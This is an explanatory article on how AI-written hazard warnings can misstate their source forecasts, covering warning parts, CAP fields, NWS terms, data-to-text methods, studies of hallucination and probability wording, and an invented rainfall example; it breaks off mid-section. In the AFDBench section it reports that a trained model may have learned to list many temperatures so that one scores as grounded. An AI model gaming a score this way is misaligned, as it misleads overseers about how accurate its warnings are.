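# AI-Written Hazard Warnings: How Fluent Text Can Misstate the Forecast

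## What a hazard warning contains and how software writes one

A hazard warning tells people that a dangerous event is happening or likely, where and when, and what to do. National weather services write warnings about storms, floods, heat and snow, and local emergency managers write others, such as those about evacuations. Each warning is based on a source forecast, meaning the data or official alert that it has to convey.

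Computers have turned forecast data into sentences since at least the 1990s, which researchers call data-to-text generation. For a long time programmers wrote the rules by hand. Large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and write by predicting what comes next, can now do the job from a short instruction. Their prose reads smoothly even when it names the wrong county or hour. The text contains a factual error wherever it contradicts the source forecast, adds to it without support, or leaves out something a user needs.

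### The parts of a warning

Much US guidance on wording goes back to the researchers Mileti and Sorensen, who in 1990 set out five kinds of content that move people to protect themselves. *The Warning Lexicon* (2023), a study that assembled ready-made phrases for 48 hazards, lists them in the order that worked best with readers: the source (who is sending the message), the hazard and its effects, the location, the guidance (what to do) and the time. PreventionWeb's *Key elements of effective warnings* has the same five but defines time slightly differently, as when the threat starts and ends. A text can easily swap this for the Lexicon's meaning, which is when people should start acting and when they should have finished.

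This scheme treats severity and likelihood as part of the description of the hazard. But forecasts give them as separate quantities, and a writer can get one right and the other wrong, so it helps to consider them separately.

Human-written warnings, the baseline for judging software, often leave parts out. In *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts*, Olson, Sutton and colleagues (2023) examined 6,080 alerts that US authorities sent to mobile phones between 2012 and 2022, and found all five parts in only 8.5% of them. Source and time were missing most often. The study did not check whether the parts that were present were correct.

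### Watch, advisory and warning

In the United States, a single word ("watch," "warning" or "advisory") conveys much of the information about a hazard's severity and likelihood. Under the National Weather Service's *Watch, Warning, and Advisory Definitions*, a watch means that the risk has risen significantly but that whether, where or when the event will occur is still uncertain. A warning means that the event is happening or very probable and threatens life or property. An advisory means that the event is just as likely as one that prompts a warning, but causes significant inconvenience. Changing a watch to a warning therefore overstates the likelihood, and changing an advisory to a warning overstates the severity.

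Terms such as "warning" and "advisory" have numerical thresholds. On the service's list for part of Michigan, a winter storm warning requires 8 inches of snow over 12 hours or more, or 6 inches within 8 hours. An advisory covers 4 to 8 inches over 12 hours or more. A severe thunderstorm warning requires winds of 58 mph or hail an inch across.

According to the FAQ for the National Weather Service's *Hazard Simplification Project*, research with partners and the public found significant confusion among its hazard terms, and the service decided to drop "Advisory" from its headlines, no earlier than 2025. Plain sentences will replace it. The National Weather Service's *Advisory & Special Weather Statement transitioning to plain language* gives the example "Hazardous travel in snow and blowing snow from 9AM to 8PM". This probably helps readers, but it also means that a person or a program has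 to compose a sentence for a headline that used to be a fixed term.

### From the forecast model to the phone

Suppose thunderstorms are nearing a county on a summer afternoon. Radar, satellites and weather stations supply observations, and a numerical weather prediction model computes how wind, rain and temperature will develop, producing long tables of numbers. Software may start writing at this stage, before anyone has made a decision. US forecasters explain their reasoning in technical notes called Area Forecast Discussions, and *AFDBench* (2026) tests whether LLMs can write such notes from weather model output.

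The forecaster then judges that gusts of 60 mph will cross the north of the county between 4 and 5 pm. Because 60 mph is over the threshold, the forecaster issues a severe thunderstorm warning.

The warning goes out as a structured file, usually in the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP), which the standards body OASIS maintains so that one file can set off sirens, broadcasts and phones. OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010) combines coded fields, which take values from a fixed list, with free text.

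| Part of the warning | Coded fields | Free-text fields |
|---|---|---|
| Source | sender identifier | sender name |
| Hazard | category, event code | event, headline, description |
| Place | polygon, circle or area code | area description |
| Time | sent, effective, onset and expiry times; urgency | description |
| Severity | Extreme, Severe, Moderate, Minor, Unknown | description |
| Likelihood | Observed, Likely (over about 50%), Possible (about 50% or less), Unlikely (about zero), Unknown | description |
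| Protective action | Shelter, Evacuate, Prepare, Avoid and others | instruction |

In such a file, "likely" covers every probability above about one half, so a program that has only the code cannot distinguish 55% from 95%, and any stronger wording is the program's own addition. The onset and expiry times are optional, as is the polygon that outlines the threatened area on a map, but a verbal description of the area is compulsory. A file can be valid even if its polygon surrounds one town and its description names another.

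Software may also write the free-text fields, where it drafts the official words themselves. The US National Weather Service limits this freedom somewhat with fixed headings. Samples in its *NWS Hazard Simplification (Haz Simp) Project Update* (2023) organize a watch under "What, Where, When, Impacts" and a flash flood warning under "Hazard, Source, Impact". Another of the agency's proposals, open for comment until July 31, 2026, would put fire-weather alerts in the first format, partly so that computers can find the vital information. The text may also be rewritten in translation, since CAP lets one alert carry a separate block of text for each language.

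US authorities send warnings to phones through Wireless Emergency Alerts, which require no sign-up. The text was limited to 90 characters until 2019 and may now run to 360, so a person or a program has to shorten the warning. *The Warning Lexicon* reports that the initial federal guidelines reserved these alerts for events coded as immediate or expected in urgency, extreme or severe in severity, and observed or likely in certainty. The codes therefore help determine whether an alert goes to phones, and the map area determines where it goes. In the invented storm, people in the north of the county could get the alarm on time, but with text about the south.

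The wording keeps changing after an alert leaves the official channels. Television stations caption the alert, and radio systems read it out in a synthetic voice. Emergency managers restate it for their own county, news sites summarise it, and chat assistants answer questions about it. Each of these steps may now involve an LLM, and people who ask a chat assistant may never see the official wording.

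### Three ways of writing the words

The oldest method uses rules and templates. *Linguistic Descriptions for Automatic Generation of Textual Short-Term Weather Forecasts* (Ramos-Soto, Bugarín and colleagues, 2014) names FoG, MultiMeteo and SumTime-Mousam as systems that weather agencies used. It also describes GALiWeather, which the researchers built for the weather agency of Galicia in Spain. The agency had forecasts in the form of symbols for 315 municipalities but could not have people write a daily text for each.

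GALiWeather works in two stages. First, rules turn forecast codes into labels. The sky forecast for four days consists of twelve codes, three a day, and each code counts as clear, partly cloudy or very cloudy. The program divides the four days into a beginning, a middle and an end with soft borders, and scores every label for every part:

score(part, label) = Σ over the 12 codes of (how far the code's time belongs to the part, from 0 to 1) × (1 if the code has that label, otherwise 0)

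The program selects the highest score in each part. If any selected score is below 3, it describes the whole period in general terms instead of chronologically. In the second stage, templates turn the labels into sentences. A meteorologist from the agency validated the content and wording of the results.

A program like this cannot name a town that is missing from its data, because its developers wrote every word and every value comes from the input or a fixed calculation on it. It can still mislead, since it is designed to leave out a single cloudy afternoon in a clear spell. A wrong entry in the table of codes would also put the same mistake into the text for every municipality where the code occurs, until someone corrected it. That kind of error is repeatable, so a test can find it.

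A harder problem is that rules need exact meanings and forecasters' language lacks them. To build SumTime-Mousam, Sripada, Reiter and colleagues collected 1,045 forecasts for North Sea oil fields, together with the model data behind them. Readers later preferred the system's wording to that of forecasters on some counts. *Exploiting a parallel TEXT* reports that phrases such as "by evening" had no agreed clock time, so the team had to infer it by matching texts to data. Different rules can also produce different numbers from the same data. In a made-up example from the paper, a southerly wind rises evenly from 5 to 13 knots over 24 hours. A rule that looks for the overall trend gives a rise to 10–15 knots by midnight. A rule that an expert forecaster suggested, which reports the first change of five knots, gives 8–13 by mid-afternoon. The team's evaluation favoured the trend rule, and the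 expert eventually agreed.

Neural models avoid the hand-written rules by learning from pairs of data and text. Training adjusts the model until its output resembles what forecasters wrote for similar data, so the quality of the pairs is crucial. In one of the Aberdeen team's examples, a wind forecast for 25 October 2000, the weather model data had an east wind at noon and an east-north-east wind at 3 pm, but the forecaster wrote north-east for early afternoon. The forecaster may have had other evidence, since satellite maps were also available. But a program that learns from many such pairs learns to write things that are not in its input. Its text tends to follow the vocabulary and layout of its examples, but it can still give a wrong number or omit a hazard.

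In the newest method, a developer prompts a general-purpose LLM with the data, written instructions and perhaps some sample texts, and the model writes the warning. This method takes the least preparation and handles requests that no one foresaw, but it also prevents the fewest errors. The model can change a figure, attach it to the wrong location, omit a hazard or fill a gap with a plausible detail from its training.

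A trial by Britain's Met Office and Amazon compared the last two methods on the Shipping Forecast, a short bulletin for 31 sea areas with a strict vocabulary. Steele, Monti and colleagues (2025), in *The promising potential of vision language models*, turned each area's forecast into a video of a second or two and further trained a model on about 1,500 pairs of video and bulletin. They also prompted an LLM with 21 examples and a description of the data in words, generated by a set of rules. They scored both by exact word matches with the forecasters' text. On sea state, 89% of the trained model's words matched, but it produced only 44% of the words it should have. For the prompted LLM, 78% of the words matched, and it produced 73% of those it should have. Across four weather elements, the average score combining these two measures was 52% for the trained model and 62% for the prompted one.

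These results are weak evidence for preferring either method, because the prompted LLM was larger and the two models received different statistics from the forecast. Exact matching also penalizes a harmless synonym as much as a wrong wind direction. The results are still informative about how the models' errors differed. The trained model's main fault was leaving words out. The prompted LLM covered more of the expected wording but also strayed from it more, except on wind, where the trained model both covered less and strayed more.

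*AFDBench* directly scores how well a text agrees with its input data, on a scale where 1 is best. Its dataset pairs 7,732 discussions by US forecasters with AI forecast data. On 1,033 cases from two offices outside the training data, further training raised a small model's agreement score from 0.881 to 0.940 and its professional style score from 0.318 to 0.619. The two scales are not comparable unit for unit, but the style score nearly doubled while agreement with the data still fell short of 1, and a reader judging by tone alone would have missed the remaining shortfall.

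### Faithfulness and forecast accuracy

A text is faithful if it agrees with its source forecast, even if the forecast turns out to be wrong. Forecast accuracy is how well the forecast matches the weather that follows. In the invented example, the storm is forecast for the north of the county from 4 to 5 pm. If the text gives that place and time but the storm collapses at 3:30 pm, the text was faithful and the forecast was wrong. If the text mistakenly puts the storm in the south and the storm then turns south, residents there get a useful warning only by luck, and the program is no more trustworthy as a result.

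Anyone who has the source forecast can check a warning's faithfulness to it before the message goes out, but accuracy can be checked only after the weather has happened. The word-matching score in the Met Office trial instead measures how closely the text resembles a forecaster's, and the forecaster may have departed from the model data for good reasons.

### How far services use LLMs for text

For weather services, the public record in 2025 and 2026 is mostly of trials. The Shipping Forecast work is a prototype, and the trade magazine Meteorological Technology International describes the Met Office as testing LLMs to draft forecast text. The US service has also used AI software to translate its forecasts and warnings. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, has invited companies and universities to collaborate on AI, but insists that national services remain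 the "single official and authoritative voice" (WMO, 2025), which is a statement of policy rather than evidence of practice. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, lists LLM-based agents among the relevant innovations in its workshop slides, *Early Warnings for All* (2025), and says that the various areas differ in maturity and uptake.

*The role of artificial intelligence for early warning systems* (Tiggeloven, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2025), a review of 324 papers, found that only 6% dealt with communicating warnings, compared with 38% that dealt with observation and forecasting.

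It is harder to tell how much emergency managers use AI. In *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, a study from the research institute RAND, Jensen, Riposo and colleagues (2026) counted 1,179 AI products that might serve US emergency managers and concluded that most state and local offices are in the earliest stages of adoption. They relied almost entirely on public information and did not observe what offices use. However, Bittle (2026), in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, reports that most agencies forbid staff to use generative AI, yet most experts think its use is already widespread.

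Both can be true, because staff can use a chatbot without their agency buying an AI system. *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) reports on workshops and interviews with 49 participants from 37 organisations. Sophisticated AI was not widespread, but participants used LLMs for research, note-taking, translation and pulling information together, some through personal accounts. The appeal is understandable, since more than half of local agencies have at most one full-time employee. If staff draft alerts through personal accounts, the agency may have no record of which words came from a model, so any estimate of how many public alerts contain AI-written text is a guess.

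## How generated text comes to misstate a forecast

An LLM writes a warning one word, or part of a word, at a time. At each step it uses its instructions, the forecast data and the text so far to compute how probable every possible next word is, then picks one of the more probable. The data make the right figures and places more probable, usually by a wide margin. But training also makes the model favour wording that is common in similar texts, so it can choose a phrase that often appears in weather reports over the one that fits the current forecast. No later step compares the chosen words with the forecast unless a developer adds one.

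### An invented example

Suppose heavy rain is on its way and a forecaster enters this record (the record and the text after it are both invented):

> 40 to 60 mm of rain; 30% chance of more than 80 mm; eastern valleys; 18:00 to 03:00; action: "leave low ground"

A model turns it into two sentences:

> Up to 60 mm of rain is likely across the region this evening, easing by midnight. Residents should stay alert.

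Nothing in the wording would look odd in a news bulletin, yet almost every phrase departs from the record.

| Text | Record | Error | What a user might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Up to 60 mm" | 40 to 60 mm | The lower end has gone and the upper end has become a ceiling | Trust a drain or flood barrier that copes with 70 mm |
| "likely" | No probability for 40 to 60 mm | Unsupported addition | Treat 60 mm as the worst that forecasters expect |
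| (nothing) | 30% chance of more than 80 mm | Serious omission | Leave a car or livestock where 80 mm would cause a flood |
| "across the region" | Eastern valleys | Wider area | In the west, cancel plans for no reason; in the valleys, miss that the danger is there |
| "this evening" | 18:00 to 03:00 | Vague start, and no mention of the hours after midnight | Set out at 7 pm, expecting the rain later |
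| "easing by midnight" | Rain until 03:00, with nothing about easing | Invented trend and an end three hours too early | Drive home along the valley road at half past midnight |
| "stay alert" | "Leave low ground" | Weaker instruction | Stay at home and watch the phone |

"Likely" is the hardest of these to judge. If there is a 30% chance of more than 80 mm, the chance of 60 mm or less is at most 70%, and it is lower if the total might fall between 60 and 80 mm. Many scales call 70% "likely", so a lenient checker might accept the word. It misleads when the warning also omits the 30% chance, because a reader who sees only "up to 60 mm" and "likely" has no reason to suspect that more than 80 mm could fall.

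Most of the errors also understate the hazard. A family in the valleys reads a lower maximum, an earlier end and a milder instruction, and each of these makes the others easier to believe.

Lack of space does not explain the result. A version that keeps everything is only nine words longer and fits easily into a phone alert: "Leave low ground in the eastern valleys. Expect 40 to 60 mm of rain from 6 pm to 3 am, with a 30% chance of more than 80 mm."

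### Familiar wording and stored knowledge

"Easing by midnight" and "stay alert" are stock phrases that do not appear in the record. The simplest explanation is that the model completed a familiar pattern, because rain forecasts usually end with when the rain will stop and public messages usually end with advice.

The design of a task can make this kind of completion almost unavoidable. In *AFDBench*, the models received data for a single six-hour forecast step but had to imitate forecasters' discussions that covered several days. Only about 14% of the two- and three-digit numbers in the forecasters' text also appeared in the models' text. Not all of the mismatches are errors, because the forecasters had more data. But a model that has data for one time step and must write about several days has to either leave gaps or take the other figures from outside its input. *False Reassurance in LLM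 Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026) examines a similar problem, in which an assistant has no alert data at all.

A model given the right data can still be influenced by what it learned in training. *Task Matters* (2025) tested models on passages that contradicted facts from their training, with instructions to ignore their own beliefs and rely only on the passage. Every model still did worse than it did with passages that didn't contradict its training. The drop appeared in tasks that require knowledge. Copying a rainfall total requires very little, so the result probably matters more for a model that interprets a forecast than for one that restates it.

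*Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed evidence from pairs of satellite images from 43 disasters. In each pair, one image was taken before the disaster, with every building intact, and the other afterwards, with visible damage. The researchers asked 27 models that accept images whether each one showed buildings damaged or destroyed by a disaster. Between runs, they changed only one sentence before the question, which named a place and never mentioned a disaster.

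| Sentence before the question | Damage reported on intact buildings | Damage reported on damaged buildings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 68.5% |
| Names the place shown | 12.6% | 72.7% |
| Names a control place with no well-known disaster | 2.5% | 54.5% |

The true place name raised false alarms more than it raised correct detections. The control names cut false alarms but also made the models miss more real damage. Both kinds of name led the models to report more or less damage depending on the place's reputation, without making them better at telling damaged buildings from intact ones.

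Several further tests suggest that stored knowledge causes the false alarms. Adding the date of the disaster to the place name raised false alarms to 21.6%. Models given the place and date but no image predicted damage in 80.3% of responses, and adding an image of intact buildings lowered that only to 23.9%. For disasters from 2025 and 2026 that particular models did not recognize, the place and date did not increase false alarms in models with public weights, where the rate went from 5.9% to 3.6%.

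From the internal states of ten of the models, the researchers could separate damaged from intact scenes equally well whether or not the request named the place. The correct information had therefore reached the point where the model forms its answer, but the answer did not match it. Telling the models to rely only on what the image showed reduced the combined effect of place and date from 14.5 to 3.3 percentage points, but it also reduced the detection of real damage by 21.3 points. Even when the prompt gave the true share of damaged buildings, an effect of 6.6 points remained.

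That last result is the closest to writing from a forecast record, since the model was given the right number. But Chen and colleagues tested damage reports, not warnings, and a satellite image is far more open to interpretation than "60 mm", so the percentages do not apply to warnings. If text-writing models behave similarly, a valley famous for a flood could get a more alarming message than an obscure valley with an identical forecast.

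### Many values in one phrase

A model with no misleading associations would still have to shorten the data, as people do. *Human Variation and Lexical Choice* (Reiter and Sripada, 2002) prints a forecast for an offshore oil rig next to the table behind it. The table gives wind direction and speed at nine times, three hours apart. The forecaster reduced these to three phrases: a west-south-westerly of 20–24 knots, falling to 10–14 from the south-south-west "by midday", then rising to 24–28 from the south-west "by evening". In the table, the wind is still blowing from the south-south-west at 22 knots at 18:00 and doesn't match the last phrase until midnight.

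The forecast is a reasonable summary, but nobody could reconstruct the table from it. A second writer, whether a person or a program, who works from the summary doesn't have the details it left out, and may put the change at 18:00 and pass that on as fact.

Turning a range into a ceiling is a small step of this kind. Like "at most", "up to" sets an upper bound, as Claus and Walch note in *Numeral Modification and Framing Effects*, though it sounds like a neutral way to introduce a figure. In the invented record, 60 mm is the top of the expected range, and the forecaster explicitly allows for more than 80.

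Readers can make the same mistake with forecasts written by people. Before the Red River flood of 1997, the National Weather Service published two possible crest levels for each town, one that assumed no more rain or snow and one that assumed a normal amount. The river had about a 50% chance of reaching or exceeding the higher level, yet many users took the two figures as a minimum and a maximum. At East Grand Forks, Minnesota, the river rose to 54.35 feet, which was 5.35 feet above the outlook according to the National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology*. The agency's original wording qualified the higher number, whereas a summary that said "up to 49 feet" would have stated the common misreading as the forecast.

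"Eastern valleys" became "the region" because a summary tends to lose the words that limit a statement. The best evidence for this comes from summaries of scientific research. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 LLM summaries with their source texts and looked for three changes: a finding about a particular number or group restated as a claim about a whole class, a past result restated as a present-tense truth, and a description turned into a recommendation. The three worst models (DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B) broadened the conclusions in 26–73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. The odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in LLM summaries of medical articles as in summaries by human experts.

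Asking for accuracy did not reduce overgeneralization. On medical abstracts, ChatGPT-4o's rate was 45% with a plain request and 60% with a request to avoid inaccuracies. Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, so not every LLM has this fault. These results may not carry over to hazard warnings, because the newest models in the study date from early 2025 and a rainfall record is much shorter than a scientific abstract. Overly broad claims are also harder to identify in science than in a forecast, where the location of a town can be checked on a map.

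The loss of the 30% chance of more than 80 mm fits the same account. A short message is meant to give the main point, which in this record seems to be 40 to 60 mm. The chance of more than 80 mm looks like a qualification, although it may be the only figure that matters to someone who lives beside a stream. A length limit makes this omission more likely if the program drops the least probable outcomes, because severe outcomes are usually less probable.

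The softened instruction is harder to trace to a study. "Stay alert" suits almost any hazard, so it is a safe continuation of almost any warning, while "leave low ground" is right for only a few. Models can also err in the opposite direction and issue advice that the source never gave, as in Peters and Chin-Yee's third category.

### What "by evening" means

Vague words for time cause trouble even in careful writing. In *Learning the Meaning and Usage of Time Phrases from a Parallel Text-Data Corpus*, Reiter and Sripada worked out what five forecasters meant by such words in 1,119 forecasts. The forecasts were an enlarged version of the North Sea collection used to develop SumTime-Mousam. They matched each wind phrase to the row of weather model data with the same direction and speed, and took the time on that row as the meaning of the phrase's time word.

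"By evening" had two main meanings. One forecaster used it for 18:00 in 30 of 37 cases, and another used it for midnight in 80 of 91. "By midday" was much more consistent, meaning 12:00 in 191 of 239 cases. The matching gave the expected answer for only 86% of phrases whose meaning was already clear, but errors on that scale could not produce a six-hour difference between the two forecasters.

Readers also disagree about what time phrases mean. In Arria's *Choosing Words to Clearly Describe Data*, Reiter recalls that some people took "by evening" to mean 18:00, others 21:00 and others midnight. The team worried that a rig crew told to expect "heavy winds by evening" might take that to mean midnight and plan to unload a supply boat at 21:00, three hours after the wind arrived.

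*Choosing Words in Computer-Generated Weather Forecasts* (Reiter, Sripada and colleagues, 2005) explains that SumTime-Mousam chose words by consistent rules and avoided those that people interpreted differently. This is easy to enforce in a program that builds its sentences from rules. An LLM learns from the text of many writers who never agreed on definitions, so it may use "evening" as one forecaster would in one message and as another would in the next. Reiter and Sripada also recommended some redundancy to prevent misunderstanding, such as adding a second detail that identifies the same thing. In a warning, that might mean "this evening, from 6 pm".

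A clearly worded message can still be wrong. Reiter reports that nearly everyone understood "by midnight" to mean midnight. In the invented example, "easing by midnight" is therefore more dangerous than "this evening", because it is wrong and readers will understand it exactly.

### What "likely" means

The record's 30% has no agreed translation into words. In the Common Alerting Protocol, it falls under "Possible". The National Weather Service office in Birmingham, Alabama, uses "chance" for a 30–50% probability of measurable rain and "likely" for 60–70%. The National Weather Service's *Graphical Hazardous Weather Outlook* labels anything from 26% to 35% "High Likelihood", but its percentage is the forecaster's confidence that a hazard will occur multiplied by the share of the area it will affect. On that scale, 80% confidence in a storm that will touch a fifth of the area gives 16%, or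 "Moderate Likelihood". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) calls a probability below 33% "unlikely". A model's training text may include all of these scales, which label the same number anything from "unlikely" to "High Likelihood".

Readers rarely recover the intended probability from a word such as "likely". Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports containing "likely", "very likely", "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Participants gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought the authors meant, and the researchers measured how far this range overlapped with the official one. For example, if a reader puts "very unlikely" at 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 points they span, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% with words alone and 66% when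 the official range followed the word in brackets. A link to a table of definitions, or a pop-up with the same information, made little difference.

A larger but less controlled quiz found similar confusion. Kucharski reports in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that more than 5,000 participants split almost evenly on whether "could happen" or "might happen" was more probable. Answers varied most widely for "realistic possibility", which has an official British definition of 40–50%.

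Forecasters prefer to express probability in words rather than numbers. *How Likely is That Chance of Thunderstorms?* covers 8,900 tweets by local offices of the US weather service. Rosen, Krocak and colleagues (2021) report in *Communicating Probability Information in Hurricane Forecasts* that less than 1% of the messages about probability gave a number, and 40% called storms or tornadoes "possible". Their own analysis of 2,138 tweets about four hurricanes found the same preference, even though forecasters have more numerical guidance for hurricanes than for thunderstorms. An LLM that faithfully imitates this style will leave out numerical probabilities.

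"Possible" is also the word on which models and people differ most. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign a probability to each of eleven expressions and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, but tended to give higher probabilities for all except "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They put "possible" at about 51%, while people put it at 37%. If such a model writes "possible" for a 51% risk, an average reader will take it as 37% and underestimate the danger.

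*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) found the opposite bias when it tested how models turn numbers into words. Nine models received sets of 100 simulated probabilities, presented as predictions of floods, cancer and four other things. For each set, the model chose one of seven expressions for how likely the event was and one of seven for how uncertain the prediction was. Judged against published definitions, all nine tended to overstate likelihood, though the best, GPT-5.4, did so by only about one percentage point on average. Both results can be true, because Petridis and colleagues asked about isolated words and Cerda-Mardini and colleagues offered a fixed list. Asking a model what "likely" means is therefore not enough to predict whether its wording will overstate or understate likelihood.

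Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also scored how well the models matched stronger words to higher numbers, on a scale from 0 to 1 that deducts points for expressions a model never uses. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for uncertainty, where every model relied on moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain". Supplying the summary statistics did not improve the scores, which suggests that the models struggled with word choice rather than arithmetic.

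The low uncertainty scores may look worse than they are. Even the least certain predictions in the experiment had a typical spread of about 7 percentage points or less, so it is not unreasonable to describe them all in similar terms. GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57 when the researchers scored the same answers against the variance of the predictions. They also acknowledge that avoiding extreme words about floods may sometimes be sensible. The likelihood result is firmer than the uncertainty result, and it shows that a strong model can consistently translate a probability into a fixed vocabulary. In the invented example, though, the model left out the 30% instead of translating it.

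### How small error rates add up

The rainfall record contains eight claims: two ends of a range, a higher threshold and its probability, a place, a start, an end and an action. Suppose that a model gets each claim wrong 1% of the time, and that an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less probable. The chance that a message contains at least one error is then

1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.077

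or about 7.7%, which is 77 messages in every thousand. A longer message with 20 claims would contain an error 18% of the time. To keep the figure for eight claims down to 1%, the model could get each claim wrong only about once in 800 times.

The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful. A model chooses each word based on the words before it, so an early mistake changes what is plausible later. For instance, "leave low ground" fits less well after "across the region", because much of a region is not low ground. A single misleading association can also distort the amount, the time and the advice together.

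Chen and colleagues found a related dependence between repeated answers. Keeping an answer only when five attempts agreed barely changed the effect of the place and date, which was 13.1 points without the filter and 13.0 with it. A majority vote among all 27 models still left an effect of 12.3 points. If the errors had been independent, requiring agreement should have removed most of them.

With a 1% error rate for each of the eight claims, the share of faulty messages depends on whether errors occur together. If they always did, 1% of messages would have all eight claims wrong. If they never did, 8% of messages would have exactly one wrong claim. The 7.7% figure, which assumes independent errors, is therefore close to the maximum. If errors cluster, fewer messages would be faulty, but each would contain more errors on average.

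A more serious problem is that an average error rate of 1% per claim can hide large differences between routine and dangerous days. If 95 of every 100 messages are routine, with an error rate of 0.5% per claim, and the other five concern rare and severe weather, with a rate of 10.5%, the average is still 1%. But about 4% of the routine messages would contain an error, compared with 59% of the severe-weather messages.

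## Studies that compare generated forecast text with its data

That calculation used invented error rates. To measure real ones, researchers give a program known data and check where its text differs from that data. They have mostly done this with routine forecasts, which weather services archive in large numbers. Only one of the larger studies covers warning messages.

### Omissions and additions in Galicia's forecasts

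In *Dealing with hallucination and omission in neural Natural Language Generation*, González-Corbelle, Alonso-Moral and colleagues (2022) tested a neural model on data from Galicia's weather agency, for which researchers had earlier built the rule-based GALiWeather. The data consisted of 3,033 tables from 2010 to 2020, each paired with a short text written by a meteorologist. Each table has 96 entries, which give one of 20 sky conditions, such as "clear" or "showers", for each of 32 zones in the morning, afternoon and night. The researchers trained a small model on most of the pairs. It wrote sentences with gaps, and a second model, trained on Spanish text, filled them. They did not try to build the best possible system because they needed errors to detect.

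Their detector matches exact words. It counts an omission when a condition appears in the table but not in the text, and a "basic" hallucination when a condition appears in the text but not in the table. It counts a "spatial" hallucination when the text puts a condition in the wrong part of Galicia, and it identifies locations using 48 place expressions from the agency's style guide.

On 272 test tables, the detector found omissions in 160 texts (59%), along with 35 basic and 11 spatial hallucinations. The omission figure is a poor measure of quality because the detector ignores synonyms and counts any condition in the table that is missing from the text, which may be only about 190 characters long. For example, one table contained "high clouds" and its text forecast mostly open skies. The detector counted an omission, but a meteorologist considered the text correct. The meteorologist also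 reviewed a random sample of the omissions and judged many of them acceptable, though the researchers don't say how many.

The hallucination count is more reliable, because the meteorologist rated all 46 cases, judging 12 admissible and 34 partly or wholly inadmissible. If no text had more than one of those 34, they affected 12.5% of the texts. The true figure may be higher, because the detector did not check times of day and would have missed a text that moved afternoon showers to the morning. The model was also trained on few examples of dangerous weather, since storms make up only 0.3% of the table entries. The published counts do not separate stormy days from calm ones, so readers cannot tell whether errors were more common on stormy days.

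### When an addition is an error

For one test table that contained showers but no hail, the model generated a forecast of cloudy skies and showers, "occasionally stormy and accompanied by hail". The meteorologist still rated the mention of hail admissible, reasoning that rain over the whole region brings a chance of hail in some places.

This has some merit because each entry in the table holds a single condition, so a forecaster cannot record a small chance of hail alongside showers. Experienced forecasters add such details from their own knowledge. In four of the 12 admissible cases, the forecaster's text also named a condition that was missing from the table. For example, one table listed only storms, but both the forecaster and the model wrote "storm with hail".

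But the model had learned from forecasters' texts that hail sometimes accompanies showers, and did not reason as the meteorologist did. It could have written the same sentence on a day when a forecaster had good reason to rule hail out, because the table had no data to distinguish the two days. The text was also more definite than the meteorologist, who spoke only of a chance of hail.

A reasonable rule would be to accept an addition if forecasters can say beforehand which data justify it, and if the text expresses as much uncertainty as they would. "Showers, with a chance of hail in places" could pass if the agency agreed that widespread showers always warrant it, but the sentence the model wrote would not. The rule should be stricter for warnings than for daily forecasts, because people who read about hail may move cars and animals, and they will assume somebody has seen evidence of it.

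The same sentence also says that the showers will be more frequent in the morning, which may be a worse error than the hail. In the three rows of the table that the researchers print, the showers are weak in the morning and stronger in the afternoon.

### Scores that reward vocabulary

*AFDBench* covers the technical discussions that US forecasters write. Exact matching is hard to apply to longer texts, so it uses three automatic scores. The score for numerical accuracy is the share of two- and three-digit numbers in the forecaster's text that also appear in the model's. It therefore compares the model's text with the forecaster's rather than with the data, and it doesn't account for what each number refers to. The style score is calculated in the same way for 11 technical words, including "trough", "ridge" and "vorticity".

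Only the third score, input grounding, uses the forecast data. It is the average of three checks:

- whether any number in the text is within 3°F of the forecast temperature (a number within 10°F earns half a point)
- whether the correct wind direction appears
- whether the text names the right pressure pattern, such as "high pressure" when the reading is above 1020 hectopascals

These checks are lenient. Suppose the data give 41°F, a west wind and 1025 hectopascals. The sentence "High pressure builds in, with west winds gusting to 41 mph and temperatures near 70" would get a perfect score because it contains the number 41, even though its temperature is 29 degrees too high. The trained model could therefore have made many errors despite its grounding score of 0.940.

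The training method explains much of why style improved so much more than grounding. For each forecast, the model wrote four discussions, a program gave them points on several criteria, and training made the better-scoring ones more likely. The model learns nothing from a criterion on which all four get the same points. Points for temperature were at their maximum from the first step, and points for wind, pressure and air mass stayed near 0.8. Points for format, which rewarded the section headings and professional vocabulary that the style score measures, rose from 0.12 to 0.30.

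Grounding and style improved about equally relative to how much each could have risen. Grounding started at 0.881 and gained half of the remaining 0.119, while style started at 0.318 and rose by 44% of its possible gain.

The researchers say the model may have learned to mention many temperatures so that one would be close enough. They think real improvement is more likely, because the score held up at two offices outside the training data. This is weak evidence, since listing many temperatures would work as well in Boston as anywhere else. No forecaster assessed the texts, and the data cover January to April 2026, which leaves out the peak of the tornado season.

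### Reports written from weather maps

Unlike *AFDBench*, *WeatherSyn* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave its model no forecast to work from. The model received only maps of the current weather around a US city and had to forecast the next four days while writing a routine report on them. If it wrongly announces a cold front for Thursday, it may have misjudged the weather or described it badly, and the test does not distinguish the two. The study does not measure faithfulness because there is no source forecast to compare the report with.

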